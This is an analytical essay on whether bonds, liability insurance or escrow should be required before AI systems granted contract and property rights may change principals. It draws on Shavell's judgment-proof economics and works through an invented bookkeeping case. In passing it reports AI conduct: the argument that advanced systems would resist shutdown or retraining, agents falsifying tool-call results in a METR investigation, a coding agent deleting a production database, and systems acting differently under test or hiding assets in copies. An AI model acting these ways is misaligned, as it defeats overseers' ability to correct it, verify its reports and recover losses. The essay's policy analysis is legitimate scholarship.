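# Bonds, insurance and escrow as conditions for AI systems to choose whom they work for

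## The proposal and the objection it is meant to answer

An AI system today works for whoever owns or rents it. Some legal scholars and philosophers want sufficiently capable systems to be able to make contracts, hold property and choose their principal, the person or organisation they work for. The usual objection is that nobody would have to answer for the harm done by a system that was free to leave its principal. One possible reply is to allow this freedom only if someone sets aside money in advance, through a surety bond, a liability insurance policy or assets in escrow.

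In an invented case, an AI system keeps the accounts of firm A, then chooses to move to firm B. Some months later, a costly error comes to light in firm A's books. Firm A has lost money, and a bank that relied on the accounts when making a loan may have too. The system holds $100,000. An error of this sort could do $1,000,000 of harm, and the chance of one is 1% a year, so the expected harm is $10,000 a year. Even if a court could take everything the system has, those harmed would still bear $900,000 of a $1,000,000 loss.

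With a surety bond, a third party (the surety) promises to pay a claimant up to a fixed sum if the bonded party fails in a duty, and the bonded party promises to repay the surety. A liability insurer takes a premium and pays the damages that the insured owes to others, up to a limit, and ordinarily does not ask for the money back. In escrow, a neutral party, or a program on a shared ledger, holds assets and releases them only on stated conditions. Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues (2026) built a working escrow for AI agents, described in *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance*. The company offering the agent deposits money to back specific promises, such as that the agent will email only the people on a list, and the program pays the user when a verifier confirms that the agent broke one.

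"Security" here means any of these. The backer is whoever provides it, such as a surety or an insurer, or possibly the system's developer, its principal, a public body or the AI system itself. Some people advocate the rights and some advocate compulsory insurance for robots, but few have proposed the whole arrangement. The proposal to require security before an AI system may change principals mostly combines ideas from economics, insurance law and the existing practice of bonding contractors and insuring professionals.

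### Why let an AI system choose its principal

The most developed argument, in Salib and Goldstein's *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), is about protecting people and doesn't depend on whether AI systems are conscious or can suffer. It concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable tasks. Salib and Goldstein expect the goals of such systems to differ somewhat from human ones. Under present law, the developer would own the system and could switch it off, retrain it or delete it. The developer would often have good reason to do so, because a system whose goals overlap 40 percent with its owner's is worth much less than a replacement whose goals overlap 80 percent. A system that plans ahead would therefore have reason to resist being shut down or changed.

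Salib and Goldstein treat this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, although both would be better off in peace. In their illustrative payoffs, each side gets 1,000 if both attack and 3,000 if neither does. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing.

They argue that a grand treaty between humans and AI systems would not help, because after a serious breach there might be no court left to sue in. But an ordinary court could enforce small bargains, such as one in which a system designs a vaccine in exchange for computing time. They model such a bargain as a sale. If neither side performs, each gets a payoff of 1, and if both perform, each gets 3. A buyer who takes the goods and keeps the money gets 5 while the seller gets 0, so without courts nobody trades. If the contract is enforceable, the cheat owes damages and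 legal costs and ends up with only 2, so performing is the better choice. After 1,667 rounds of gaining 3, each side has more than the 5,000 it could have gained from a surprise attack.

That last step fails if a side discounts future gains by more than 0.06% a round, because an endless stream of 3s is then worth less than 5,000. Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting and remark that including it would generally just mean more rounds, but above that rate no number of rounds is enough. Cooperation can survive a discount rate of roughly 20% a year if the two sides bargain once a day, but only about 0.7% if they bargain once a month. The payoffs are only illustrative, so neither figure is a forecast. Salib and Goldstein concede two other limits. Even with contracts, both sides still attack if each expects the other to, and a system powerful enough to win with trivial losses would have no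 reason to trade.

Contract rights are not enough on their own. Without property rights, the owner could confiscate whatever the system earned. If the system could not sue in tort (the law of civil wrongs), anyone could force it into an agreement by threatening to damage or destroy it. Salib and Goldstein therefore propose contract, property and tort rights as a package, and point out that corporations already have all three. The freedom to change principals follows from the right to contract, because a system that may deal with any willing counterparty can agree to work for firm A and later for firm B.

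There is also an economic argument, which Windfall Trust's *AI Rights for Human Flourishing* sets out in a companion essay. Workers who can choose their employer tend to go where the pay is higher, and higher pay is a rough sign that the work is worth more to others. An owner has different interests. OpenAI, for example, would probably not let its best models work as researchers at Anthropic, even if that were the most valuable thing they could do. And if systems are unpaid, there are no wages to show where their work is worth most, so one with Einstein's abilities might be left doing customer service. The essay draws on the history of human bondage, including an estimate that abolishing serfdom in Russia raised industrial output by 39% to 86% and total output by nearly 18%.

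The analogy with serfdom is limited, because a serf had every reason to slack, whereas an AI system's effort depends a good deal on how its developer trained it. The point about prices is also weaker than the point about rivals. A developer that rents its system to anyone does see prices, and firm B could get its bookkeeper by outbidding firm A. Misallocation is a serious worry mainly where the owner would refuse the sale at any reasonable price, usually because the buyer is a competitor.

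Advocates also believe these rights would make AI systems easier to hold to account. Salib and Goldstein observe that a system that already expects its owner to shut it down has little more to fear from a penalty. If it had property and the prospect of future business, a court could fine it in proportion to the violation, or bar it from certain transactions, much as a dishonest attorney can be disbarred. Advocates would also attach duties to the rights, such as disclosing information to regulators, logging how the system uses computing power, and not improving its own capabilities without human oversight. On the Windfall Trust account, the law can currently reach an AI system only indirectly, by holding a human proxy liable in the hope that this affects the system.

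### The accountability objection

Critics draw the opposite conclusion. They argue that people harmed by a system can sue its owner, but lose that recourse once the system can leave. In the bookkeeping case, firm A bears the loss. Firm B had no part in the error, the developer no longer gives the orders, and the system has its $100,000 and cannot be imprisoned.

Legislators take this seriously. *Can AI be conscious in Ohio*, a summary of research on bills in twelve US states, lists human accountability for harm among the sponsors' main motives, along with religious belief and child safety. James (2026) reported in September, in *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*, that Kentucky Representative Adrielle Camuel is introducing a bill to confirm that AI cannot be a person and that nobody can use it to avoid criminal liability. Even AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early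 to Ban AI Personhood* (2026), which opposes such laws, counts reduced human accountability among the real risks of giving AI systems legal status.

"Accountability" covers several demands, however, and they come apart as soon as money is involved.

Money from any source can compensate victims. Firm A and its bank, for example, do not much care whether the $1,000,000 comes from the system, its developer or an insurance company.

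Deterrence, unlike compensation, depends on who loses the money. Whoever decides how much care to take should be worse off if they take too little. If an insurer pays the whole $1,000,000 and the system's own position does not change, the victims are compensated but the system has no more reason to check its figures than before. A system that had to pay on its own would not be fully deterred either. If it has $100,000 and could owe $1,000,000, it is what economists call judgment-proof, meaning that it could not pay the damages it owed.

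People who have been harmed also expect somebody to appear, produce the records, explain what happened and why, and accept a judgment. Payment alone does not meet that expectation. An AI agent's own account is poor evidence of what it did. Hua and colleagues cite an investigation by METR, an independent evaluator, of an attack by OpenAI agents on the Hugging Face platform. The investigators found agents altering what their tool calls returned in about 7% of the transcripts they reviewed. In the bookkeeping case the evidence is also scattered, since the books are at firm A, the logs may be with the developer, and the system is working at firm B.

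Finally, someone has to be able to stop the wrongdoer from continuing. Even if firm A is fully compensated, the system may still be making the same mistake in firm B's accounts, and because software is easy to copy, other instances may be making it elsewhere.

### Who pays for AI harm today

The bookkeeping case could not arise in this form today. Alexander, Simon and Pinard (2025), in *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?*, found that where the law has settled the question, it treats AI systems as objects that cannot hold rights or duties. An AI system therefore cannot make an enforceable contract. Salib and Goldstein point out that the other party may refuse to perform without penalty, and that the owner may take any proceeds or forbid the bargain. The $100,000 would belong to the owner, who would also decide whether the system moved to firm B.

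When an object or animal does harm, courts look for a person to hold responsible. In litigation over Toyota and Tesla cars, according to Alexander and colleagues, the courts examined the conduct of the driver, the manufacturer and others along the supply chain. In *Garcia v. Character AI*, a case about harm from a chatbot's words, the plaintiff held the company responsible, and the company implied in its motion to dismiss that the user was responsible. Sometimes nobody is clearly responsible, because nobody intended or could easily have foreseen what the system did. Scholars call this the responsibility gap. Alexander and colleagues nonetheless think that existing law can handle the AI systems of 2025 through strict liability (which requires no proof of fault), shared liability, employers' liability for their employees, and compulsory insurance. They think that making current systems legal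 persons would cause more confusion than it resolved.

By September 2026, four US states had laws against AI personhood, according to AI Frontiers: Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee. Idaho's dates from 2022. North Dakota's became law in April 2023, according to Bloomberg Law's *US States Target AI With a Medley of Regulatory Measures* (2023), and Utah's followed in 2024. Tennessee's bill had passed the legislature by April 2026, according to JD Supra's *Proposed State AI Law Update* (2026).

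The Utah Legislature (2024) forbade any governmental entity to grant or recognise legal personhood in artificial intelligence, and it defined personhood to include the rights and obligations of persons other than individuals. The ban therefore covers the corporate kind of status that Salib and Goldstein have in mind, as well as anything resembling human rights. The immediate effect is small, since AI systems had no such rights to lose. According to AI Frontiers, the main consequence is that judges can no longer develop the law towards AI personhood. The four statutes do not settle whether AI systems may run a company that humans own, which leaves some room for arrangements such as the "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp.

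The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469*, a stricter bill that is not among those four laws, would write the accountability objection into law. An AI system could not own property or serve as an officer, director or manager of a company, and any attempt to hold the system itself liable would be void. Its assets would count as those of the person responsible for its development, deployment or operation. "The owner or user who directed or employed the AI" would be responsible for harm, and developers would be liable for defects. Owners would have to supervise their systems, report serious incidents and comply with investigations. A parent company could lose its protection from liability if it deliberately underfunded an AI subsidiary.

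This meets most of the demands in an ordinary case but fits the bookkeeping case rather badly. Firm A employed the AI when the error occurred, so the firm would be liable to the bank for the mistake and also bear its own loss, unless it could show a defect and recover from the developer. A supporter of the bill would reply that the system should never have been able to leave.

Recovering the loss from the developer or provider is not easy either. According to Hua and colleagues, OpenAI's business terms of May 2025 and Anthropic's commercial terms of June 2025 capped liability at twelve months of fees, with some exceptions. If firm A had been paying $2,000 a month, such a cap would limit its claim to $24,000, or 2.4% of a $1,000,000 loss. The cap binds the customer who accepted it but generally not a third party like the bank, which would have to prove its case without a contract to rely on.

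A company may compensate a customer beyond what the contract requires, but the customer cannot count on it. After a coding agent from Replit deleted a customer's production database in 2025, for example, the chief executive publicly promised a refund. Hua and colleagues add that existing remedies are slow, depend on human judgment, and may leave the customer asking the company it is claiming against for evidence. Any system of security should therefore be compared with the present situation, in which victims of AI error can sue the AI's owner, but the owner may not owe, or pay, the full amount.

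### Earlier versions of the idea

Alexander and colleagues date awareness of the problem to the 1990s at the latest, citing Lawrence Solum's *Legal Personhood for Artificial Intelligences* (1992). Solum asked whether an AI system could serve as a trustee, managing property for someone else. One objection he considered was that such a trustee could neither compensate the beneficiaries for a breach of duty nor be punished for it. He proposed insurance as a way to provide compensation, but insurance does not address the lack of punishment.

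Curtis Karnow's *Liability for Distributed Artificial Intelligences* (1996) proposed a way to pay for harm caused by programs that interact across networks, where he thought it would be hopeless to trace a loss to one person's fault. Developers would submit a program to a "Turing Registry" for certification and pay a premium that rose with its riskiness. The registry would pay for harm involving certified programs without determining who was at fault. The program would not have to own anything or be a legal person.

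In its resolution of 16 February 2017 on civil law rules for robotics, the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider compulsory insurance for certain categories of robot, with a compensation fund to cover damage where no insurance existed. Manufacturers, programmers, owners and users who contributed to a fund or took out insurance jointly might receive limited liability in return. The Parliament also suggested that, in the long run, the most sophisticated autonomous robots might become "electronic persons" responsible for making good the damage they cause. This suggestion attracted most of the attention, and experts protested against it in an open letter in 2018.

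Another provision of the resolution is more relevant to the present problem. Each robot would have an individual number in a European register linking it to its fund, so that anyone dealing with the robot could find out who had contributed to the fund and how much it covered. With such a register, the bank and firm B could have checked what cover firm A's bookkeeper had before the bank lent and firm B hired.

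## Why damages alone do not work on a party with few assets

Courts rely on damages to make people careful. Someone who must pay for the harm they do has a reason to prevent it, and the court need not decide in advance which precautions they should take. But this works only on people who can pay. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), by Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, analyzes what happens when they cannot. His *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (2005) compares those two remedies. The figures in the bookkeeping case come from the second paper. Neither paper is about AI or considers a party that has only just become free to own anything.

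### Too little care and too much risk

In the model, a party has assets y and might do harm of size h. It chooses how much to spend on care, x, and the probability of harm, p(x), falls as x rises, though each extra dollar helps less than the one before. The party is strictly liable and cares only about its average outcome. Counting everyone's costs, its activity costs

x + p(x)·h

but a party that loses everything it has can lose no more than that, so its own cost is

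x + p(x)·min(y, h)

where min(y, h) is the smaller of its assets and the harm. If y is at least h, the two expressions are the same and the party's best choice is also the best choice overall. If y is less than h, two things go wrong.

A party with few assets takes too little care. When the possible harm is $1,000,000, spending another dollar on checking is worthwhile if it cuts the risk by more than one in a million. The bookkeeping system can lose only $100,000, so it stops checking once another dollar would cut the risk by less than one in 100,000. It skips the worthwhile checks between those two thresholds, and it would skip more if it had fewer assets.

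The system also takes on too much risky work. The expected harm from keeping firm A's books is $10,000 a year, but the system's expected liability is only $1,000. If the job is worth $4,000 a year to the system after its running costs, it will accept, although refusing would leave everyone together $6,000 better off. Shavell's own example is an electric utility with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant that could cause billions in losses.

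Shavell treats care as effort, but an AI system's care would mostly be computing time, which costs money. This matters a little, because a claimant can't take money already spent on care. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, credits the point to the economist Randolph Beard and agrees with Shavell that it matters less when accidents are rare. If the probability of an accident is 1%, a dollar of checking effectively costs the system 99 cents, and the one-cent saving is far too small to make up for ignoring nine-tenths of the harm.

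A negligence rule gives the party a stronger reason to take care. The party pays only if it took less than due care, so enough care removes the liability entirely instead of just making it less likely. Suppose due care means running a set of checks that cost $700 and cut the risk from 1% to 0.9%. The checks prevent $1,000 of expected harm, so they are worth running. Under strict liability they save the system only $100, so it skips them. Under negligence they save it the whole $1,000 of expected liability, so it runs them, although with assets of $60,000 it would skip them under either rule. But a careful system pays nothing when something goes wrong, so Firm A and the bank bear the loss, and the system still has no reason to turn down work that does more harm than good. A court would also have to establish which checks the system ran, using records that several companies may hold.

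The problem affects companies as well as poor individuals. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026) finds it among companies that sell legal help from AI systems. These are often young firms with little money and thousands of users, so one systematic error could cause losses many times larger than the firm's assets.

The same problem would arise in the A-corp, a company owned by humans and run by AI systems. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, would give the owners limited liability, so they would normally lose no more than their stake. If the owners put in $100,000 and the company can do $1,000,000 of harm, the company again cannot pay for all the harm it can do. Arbel and colleagues answer that courts can already make owners pay personally when a company has too little capital, and that lawmakers could go as far as unlimited liability if experience showed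 it was needed. The court remedy helps only if the owners are rich enough to pay, and they must guess how much capital a court will later consider adequate.

Studies of environmental liability find strong signs that damages deter a party less when it cannot pay them in full, according to Trout, who works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company and so has an interest in the answer. Trout also reports that compulsory insurance can help. For large companies, the problem matters only in catastrophes.

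### Requiring assets

One remedy is to require a minimum level of assets from anyone who does the work. This keeps out the parties with the weakest incentives, but Shavell objected in 1986 that it is "undiscriminating in whom it excludes". A chemical plant might be able to cause several million dollars in losses but have expected losses of only about $100,000. A $2 million minimum would exclude operators who would gladly pay the $100,000.

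For this reason, the best requirement is lower than the full harm. Suppose the state lowers the requirement for bookkeepers from $1,000,000 to $990,000. The newcomers would still have to pay for 99% of any harm they did, so they would be almost as careful as they should be, and the few unsuitable jobs they accepted would be only slightly unsuitable. But some of them would do work worth far more than its risk. The first small reduction therefore brings a gain and does almost no harm. As the requirement falls further, the newcomers' incentives get worse, until admitting more of them does more harm than good. In Shavell's model, a requirement is worth having only if the average gain from the activity is smaller than the expected harm when nobody takes care.

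This result depends on care making accidents less likely. Kim and Koh (2019), in *Minimum Asset and Liability Insurance Requirements on Judgment-Proof Individuals*, assumed instead that care makes accidents smaller, as when a bookkeeper reconciles the accounts every week so that an error cannot grow for months. A party gains nothing from reducing a loss if the smaller loss would still take everything it has. Suppose weekly reconciliation costs $2,000 a year and reduces the size of an error from $1 million to $300,000, with the probability still 1%. It prevents $7,000 of expected harm, but a system with $100,000 in assets would lose all of it either way, so it has no financial reason to reconcile. Neither does a system with $400,000, because its expected liability falls by only $1,000. A system breaks even on reconciliation at $500,000 in assets.

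Requiring $300,000, the most harm a careful system could do, would therefore let in systems that take no care. Kim and Koh find that if carelessness does enough damage, the best rule excludes every party that would be careless, which in this example means requiring $500,000. Much of a good bookkeeper's work is catching errors early, so their version may fit bookkeeping at least as well as Shavell's.

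### Requiring insurance

A party with few assets has little reason to buy insurance voluntarily. Full cover would cost the bookkeeping system $10,000 a year, and $9,000 of that would cover losses it could never pay. A party that dislikes risk may still buy insurance if it has enough to protect, but the poorest will not, so the law has to require them to buy it.

Most of the statutes that Shavell examined let a party combine insurance with its own money. It may take part if its assets, minus the premium, plus its cover, reach a required amount z:

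y − π + c ≥ z

where π is the premium and c is the cover. Shavell assumes that premiums are fair, meaning that they equal the insurer's expected payout, so $500,000 of cover costs $5,000. Real insurers also charge for their expenses and profit.

The effect on care depends on whether the premium changes with the system's behaviour. If it does, a system with $500,000 of cover that cuts its risk by 0.1 percentage points saves $500 in premiums and is slightly less likely to lose its own money. The same improvement is worth $100 to an uninsured system. The table extends Shavell's figures to two larger amounts of cover. The social value of the improvement is $1,000 in every case.

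| Arrangement | Fair premium | System's expected cost, including the premium | Value to the system of cutting the risk by 0.1 points if the premium tracks care | Value if the premium is fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No insurance | $0 | $1,000 | $100 | $100 |
| $500,000 of cover | $5,000 | $5,950 | about $590 | $95 |
| Own assets plus cover reach $1,000,000 | $9,091 | $10,000 | $1,000 | $91 |
| $1,000,000 of cover | $10,000 | $10,000 | $1,000 | $0 |

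The figures in the third column affect which jobs the system accepts. With $500,000 of cover, it refuses the job worth $4,000 to it but would still take one worth $8,000. Once cover and assets together equal the full harm, it accepts only jobs worth more to it than their expected harm.

If insurers can observe care, a rule that counts insurance works better than one that counts only assets. Suppose a requirement that assets and insurance cover total at least $1,000,000 replaces an asset requirement of $300,000. Every system that could work before still can, and those with less than $1,000,000 in assets now have better incentives. Systems with between $10,000 and $300,000 can also work, because $10,000 is enough to buy the necessary cover.

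Both rules help some victims more than others. Shavell thinks such requirements tend to be undesirable when the only people at risk are a firm's own customers, because customers who know about a risk will pay less for the service. Firm A chose its bookkeeper and could have asked for a lower price or proof of insurance, while the bank had no say. His argument depends on customers knowing the risk, and they may not know it when a system has no record of independent work. Even so, the case for making the requirements compulsory is stronger for protecting the bank than for protecting Firm A.

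Compensating the bank may be the main reason legislators pass these laws. Shavell puts more weight on incentives, because courts are an expensive way to get money to victims. In one survey of American tort claims, published in 2002, victims received only 42% of what defendants paid.

### When the insurer cannot see how much care the system takes

If the premium does not depend on care, insurance can make the party less careful than it would have been without insurance. The familiar reason is moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when someone else bears the loss. For example, a bookkeeping system with $1,000,000 of cover would tend to take less care because its insurer bears losses up to that amount.

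Partial cover reduces what a system has to lose by the price of the premium. A system with $100,000 of assets and $500,000 of cover still loses everything if it causes a $1,000,000 loss, but it has already spent $5,000 on the premium, so it has only $95,000 left to lose. Shavell calls this premium-related moral hazard. The last column of the table shows that the effect is small in the bookkeeping case, because accidents are rare and cover is cheap. The last two rows show that how a law defines the $1,000,000 requirement matters in practice. If the law counts the system's own assets towards that sum, the system has about $91,000 at stake, but if it demands $1,000,000 of cover, the system has nothing to lose.

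Shavell gives one example in which compulsory insurance is still better than a minimum-asset rule and another in which it is worse. In the first, care does not affect the risk, and each party has a 10% chance of doing harm of 100, so the expected harm is 10. Two-thirds of the parties would gain 5 from the activity and should stay out, while the rest would gain 15 and should take part. A minimum-asset rule must require 50 to keep out the low-gain parties, because a party with less has an expected liability below 5. But this also excludes high-gain parties with assets under 50. If a party's assets and insurance cover must instead total 100, taking part costs each party an expected 10. Low-gain parties then stay out, and any high-gain party with assets of at least 10 can take part.

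In the second example, care costing 2.49 cuts the probability of the same harm from 15% to 10%. Some parties have assets of 50 and others have 20. With an asset requirement of 50, only the richer group can take part, and they take care because it saves them 2.50 in expected liability. If the requirement is insurance instead, a low one lets in the poorer group, who take no care. A requirement high enough to deter the poorer group also forces the richer group to buy insurance. The premium leaves the richer group with about 46, so care saves them only 2.32, less than it costs, and they stop taking it.

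The second example depends on a margin of 0.01, so it shows that insurance can be the worse option but gives no reason to expect that it often is. Trout suggests that asset requirements may be better where a party mainly controls the probability of an accident, and insurance where it mainly controls the size. This oversimplifies Shavell, because insurance is better in his model even when care affects only the probability, provided that the insurer can observe that care. For AI systems, the choice therefore depends a good deal on what insurers can monitor.

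### Systems that start with nothing

Both rules exclude some parties whose work is worth more than its risk. In the bookkeeping example, the asset requirement excludes anyone with less than $300,000, and even the insurance rule excludes anyone who cannot pay the $10,000 premium. Both would probably exclude a newly freed AI system, which has had no chance to save because its earnings until then belonged to its owner.

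Shavell gives two reasons why someone might be unable to pay the premium for an activity that is worth more to them than the premium. The benefit may not be money, as when a person drives to see a film, or it may be money that arrives only after the work is done. The second reason fits an AI system, but a firm that can borrow against its future gains can pay the premium and need not be excluded. A bookkeeping system that earns enough could pay a premium of about $833 a month out of its fees. An asset requirement would be harder to meet, because the system would have to borrow the whole $300,000 and leave it untouched. Even with insurance, someone has to pay the first month's premium and take a chance on a bookkeeper with no history.

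In the model, a person who is excluded does nothing, and society loses the whole value of their work. But an AI system that could not meet the requirement would presumably go on working for its owner, who may well have more money to pay for its mistakes. Society would then lose only the difference between the value of that work and the value of what the system might have done for firm B.

Salib and Goldstein want AI systems to have rights so that they gain more from trade than from resisting humans. That reasoning does not apply to a system too poor to trade on its own account. If new systems are usually the most capable, a strict requirement for bonds, insurance or escrow would shut out the systems whose cooperation matters most, at least until they found a backer.

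### Paying judgments out of future earnings

In *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety*, an interview with Filan, Salib suggested that the law could deny bankruptcy to AI systems, a remedy that requires no money in advance. People are judgment-proof partly because bankruptcy lets them escape their debts, he said. An AI system that owed more than it had could instead pay the rest over time, and if its expected earnings were high, the debt would still be worth something to the victims. Salib added that he was not an expert on bankruptcy and that this might be a bad idea.

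In Shavell's terms, the proposal adds future earnings to y. Suppose the bookkeeping system can earn $100,000 a year more than it costs to run. After handing over its savings, it would owe $900,000, which it could pay off in nine years, or a little over twelve with interest at 5%. If it expected to keep working that long, it would have the full $1,000,000 at stake and a reason to take proper care, so nobody would have to exclude it for being poor.

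Filan raised the difficulty that each system has a "shelf life" if developers keep producing better models. Suppose that after two years a new model can keep the same books for less than the old one's running costs. By then the old system has paid its $100,000 of savings and $200,000 of earnings, and the victims never receive the other $700,000. A system that foresaw this would behave as if y were $300,000. That is better than $100,000, but its expected liability would be $3,000 a year, against expected harm of $10,000.

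Before Filan raised this, Salib had said that he expects AI labour as a whole to become extremely valuable, which would make judgment-proofness less of a problem, though he conceded that some systems might earn little because they are worse than others. That concession is important because Firm A has a claim against one particular system, and is no better off if that system's successor grows rich. Later in the interview, Salib said that a less capable AI system probably faces a greater threat from competition with better AI systems than from humans, because the better systems do almost the same work as it does.

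He replied to Filan that humans might agree not to release ever more capable competitors if the first such system promised in return not to improve itself rapidly. He had not worked this idea out, and it would be an extraordinary concession to make so that debts could be collected, because every developer would have to hold back its new models, even developers that had never dealt with the debtor.

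Earnings may also collapse just when the victims need them. A serious error in firm A's books would make other firms reluctant to hire the system that made it. If the fault lies in the underlying model, other copies may have made the same mistake for other clients, and all of them would owe money while demand for their work was falling.

After the first judgment, a system may owe more than it can ever repay. If creditors take everything it earns beyond its running costs, another judgment cannot take anything more from it. In Shavell's model, a party with no assets takes no care. The system would keep doing firm B's books with less reason to check them than before its first mistake. A court could let it keep part of its earnings, but the victims would then wait longer for their money and would collect less if a new model was due to replace the system.

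The short working life of a model also makes it harder to borrow for a premium. A lender would lend no more than it expected the system to earn before something better replaced it. But a premium of $10,000 is much smaller than a judgment of $1,000,000, and two good years of earnings would easily cover it.

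## Surety bonds and how one would work for an AI system

A surety bond is closer to a loan than to an insurance policy, because the surety lends its credit and expects to get back whatever the bond costs it. *Bond, Contractual and Statutory Provisions and the General Agreement of Indemnity*, Shahinian and Kantar's chapter in an American Bar Association manual, explains how this works for building contractors. The US government has required bonds on its building projects since 1893, so lawyers have had a long time to settle the practical questions. How far their answers apply to an AI system is partly guesswork.

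### From application to repayment

Suppose the law lets AI systems make contracts, and firm A will hire the bookkeeping system only if it has a $1,000,000 bond. The system applies to a surety for the bond, as a contractor does for a building project. The bond protects firm A in the same way that the contractor's bond protects the building's owner.

The surety first investigates the applicant. According to Shahinian and Kantar, it wants to know whether the applicant can do the work, takes its obligations seriously, and has enough money to finish the job and repay the surety if necessary. *10 Things You Should Know About Surety Bonds*, a 2005 trade leaflet that the State of Nevada distributes, lists references, relevant experience, equipment, credit history and a bank line of credit among the things a surety checks. Sureties try to turn away anyone who is likely to fail, so the fee is mainly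 a charge for the investigation.

The fee is usually between 0.5% and 3% of the contract price. For a building, that price roughly indicates how much the surety could lose. A bookkeeper's error can cost far more than the bookkeeper charges, so a surety would presumably apply the rate to the bonded amount instead. The fee for a $1 million bond would then be $5,000 to $30,000.

If firm A later finds the error, it makes a claim. Under a standard American construction bond, the building's owner first warns the contractor and the surety that it may declare a default, and they can meet to discuss it. The owner then declares the default, ends the contract and agrees to hand over the unpaid part of the price. The surety may let the contractor finish, finish the job itself, bring in a replacement or pay money, up to the maximum stated in the bond.

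These steps suit a half-built school better than a set of accounts. By the time someone finds the error, the system has moved to firm B and there is no contract left to end. The surety could pay another bookkeeper to correct the books, but that would not undo a loan the bank had already made. A bond for bookkeepers would therefore have to cover losses, including those discovered after the bookkeeper has left.

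If the surety accepts the claim and pays firm A $1,000,000, the system must repay it under their indemnity agreement. Under such agreements, the bonded party also owes the surety's legal costs and must usually deposit collateral on demand once a claim arrives, before anyone has decided whether the claim is valid. The surety may also inspect the bonded party's records and collect money that other customers owe the bonded party. Here the surety would take the system's $100,000 and could then take what firm B owed for the system's work.

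After an insurance payment of the same size, the system would still have its $100,000, less the premium. Insurers expect losses and set premiums to cover them, whereas sureties expect repayment, so some can charge as little as 0.5%. But the bookkeeping system could repay only a tenth of a $1,000,000 loss from its savings. With a 1% chance of that loss each year, the surety would lose about $9,000 a year on average, before its own expenses, so a fee of $5,000 would be too low. For a system with so few assets, a bond amounts to an insurance policy with a $100,000 deductible, and the surety would have to price it as insurance.

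### When the surety can withdraw, and who can claim

A surety normally cannot withdraw a construction bond while the work is under way, though it can refuse to issue the next one. Bonds that people need to practise a trade often run until someone cancels them. US freight brokers, who arrange for trucking companies to carry other firms' goods, need such a bond. *Property broker surety bond or trust fund* (2026), a section of the US government's online code of regulations (eCFR), requires them to keep a bond or trust fund of $75,000 in place. The surety may cancel the bond on 30 days' written notice to the regulator, the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA).

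If a payment reduces the bond below $75,000, the regulator warns the broker, who has seven business days to restore the bond or settle the claims another way. If the broker does neither, the regulator suspends the broker's registration. When a broker changes sureties, the old surety remains liable for contracts the broker made before the change.

A similar rule for AI bookkeepers would stop a system from working once it had used up its bond and could not replace it. Firm A could also claim on the original bond after the system had moved to firm B and found a new surety. However, when a broker fails financially, its surety must accept claims for only 60 days after the public notice, which is too short for an error that takes months to discover.

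In the bookkeeping case, the bond might not cover the bank. Construction lenders have the same problem, and some persuade the surety to add them to the bond that protects the owner. The bank could do this too if it knew about the bond before it made the loan. The freight rule instead protects shippers and trucking companies as a class. For bookkeepers, the class might be clients and anyone who relies on the accounts when making a loan.

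A bond that protects many people may not be large enough to pay all their claims in full. FMCSA's *Broker and Freight Forwarder Financial Responsibility* (2023) estimated that 1.3% of brokers have a claim paid from their security each year. The average claim is about $1,900, but 18% of those brokers may face claims totalling more than their $75,000 security, in which case each claimant generally receives a proportionate share of it. If a single $1,000,000 bond covered all of an AI system's work, and ten clients each lost $1,000,000 to the same mistake, each would get $100,000.

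### What a surety could learn about an AI system

A surety could test an AI bookkeeper on more trial work than any human applicant could do, by running copies of the system side by side on hundreds of invented sets of accounts and counting the serious errors. If errors are independent, about 300 simulated years without a serious one would give 95% confidence that the true rate was below 1% a year. The result would be only as reliable as the invented accounts were similar to firm A's, and a system that recognised the test might be more careful than usual.

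A surety would find it harder to judge whether the system takes its obligations seriously. A newly independent system has no credit history. Other copies of the same model may have worked for their owners for years, but their record is useful only while the model stays the same. New training, instructions or tools could change how the system behaves, so a surety would probably want to reassess it after any substantial change.

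Copies also increase the surety's risk. If it bonds ten copies of one model for $1,000,000 each, and they all make the same mistake, it owes $10,000,000 at once. Ten separate contractors are less likely to all make the same mistake. The surety would therefore need to limit the total amount it bonds across copies of any one model, however well that model did in tests.

Access to records would be another problem. An indemnity agreement lets the surety inspect records that the bonded party holds, but the bookkeeping system may hold neither the books nor the logs. Before issuing the bond, the surety would need firm A and the developer to agree to open their records, because either might have reasons to refuse later.

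### What the promise to repay is worth

When a contractor is a small company, sureties usually want its owners to sign the indemnity agreement along with the company. They also want the owners' spouses to sign because, as Shahinian and Kantar warn, contractors often keep assets in a spouse's name. An AI system might similarly move its money to another copy of itself before the surety could collect.

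The surety could ask the developer or firm B to sign alongside the system. For an A-corp, it could ask the human owners, who would then give up their limited liability to the surety. A wealthy co-signer might bring the fee back into the ordinary range. But a developer that signed could lose $900,000 through the error of a system it no longer controlled, and would presumably want some control in return. The surety could instead demand $1,000,000 in collateral at the start, but a system with that much money would have little need of a surety.

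A bond also gives the system less incentive to be careful than the bond's size suggests. Ignoring the fee, the system can lose only its own $100,000, the same amount it could lose with no security. The indemnity agreement preserves this incentive, which full insurance at a fixed premium would remove. The other $900,000 compensates the victims but doesn't make the system more careful.

That changes if the system has to repay the surety out of later earnings, or if a claim makes it hard to get another bond. A system that expects to earn $100,000 a year for two more years could lose $200,000 if nobody will bond it again. But it cannot repay the surety from earnings if it cannot work. A surety still owed $900,000 may therefore have a reason to keep bonding a system it would reject as a new applicant.

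### Bonds that workers post themselves

Economists have studied a simpler kind of bond, in which a worker hands over money and loses it if caught misbehaving. Becker and Stigler (1974), in *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and Compensation of Enforcers*, considered it as a way to stop officials from taking bribes. If misconduct would bring a gain of g, the chance of detection is p, and the worker would forfeit b, the bond deters when

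p × b > g

so b has to be greater than g/p.

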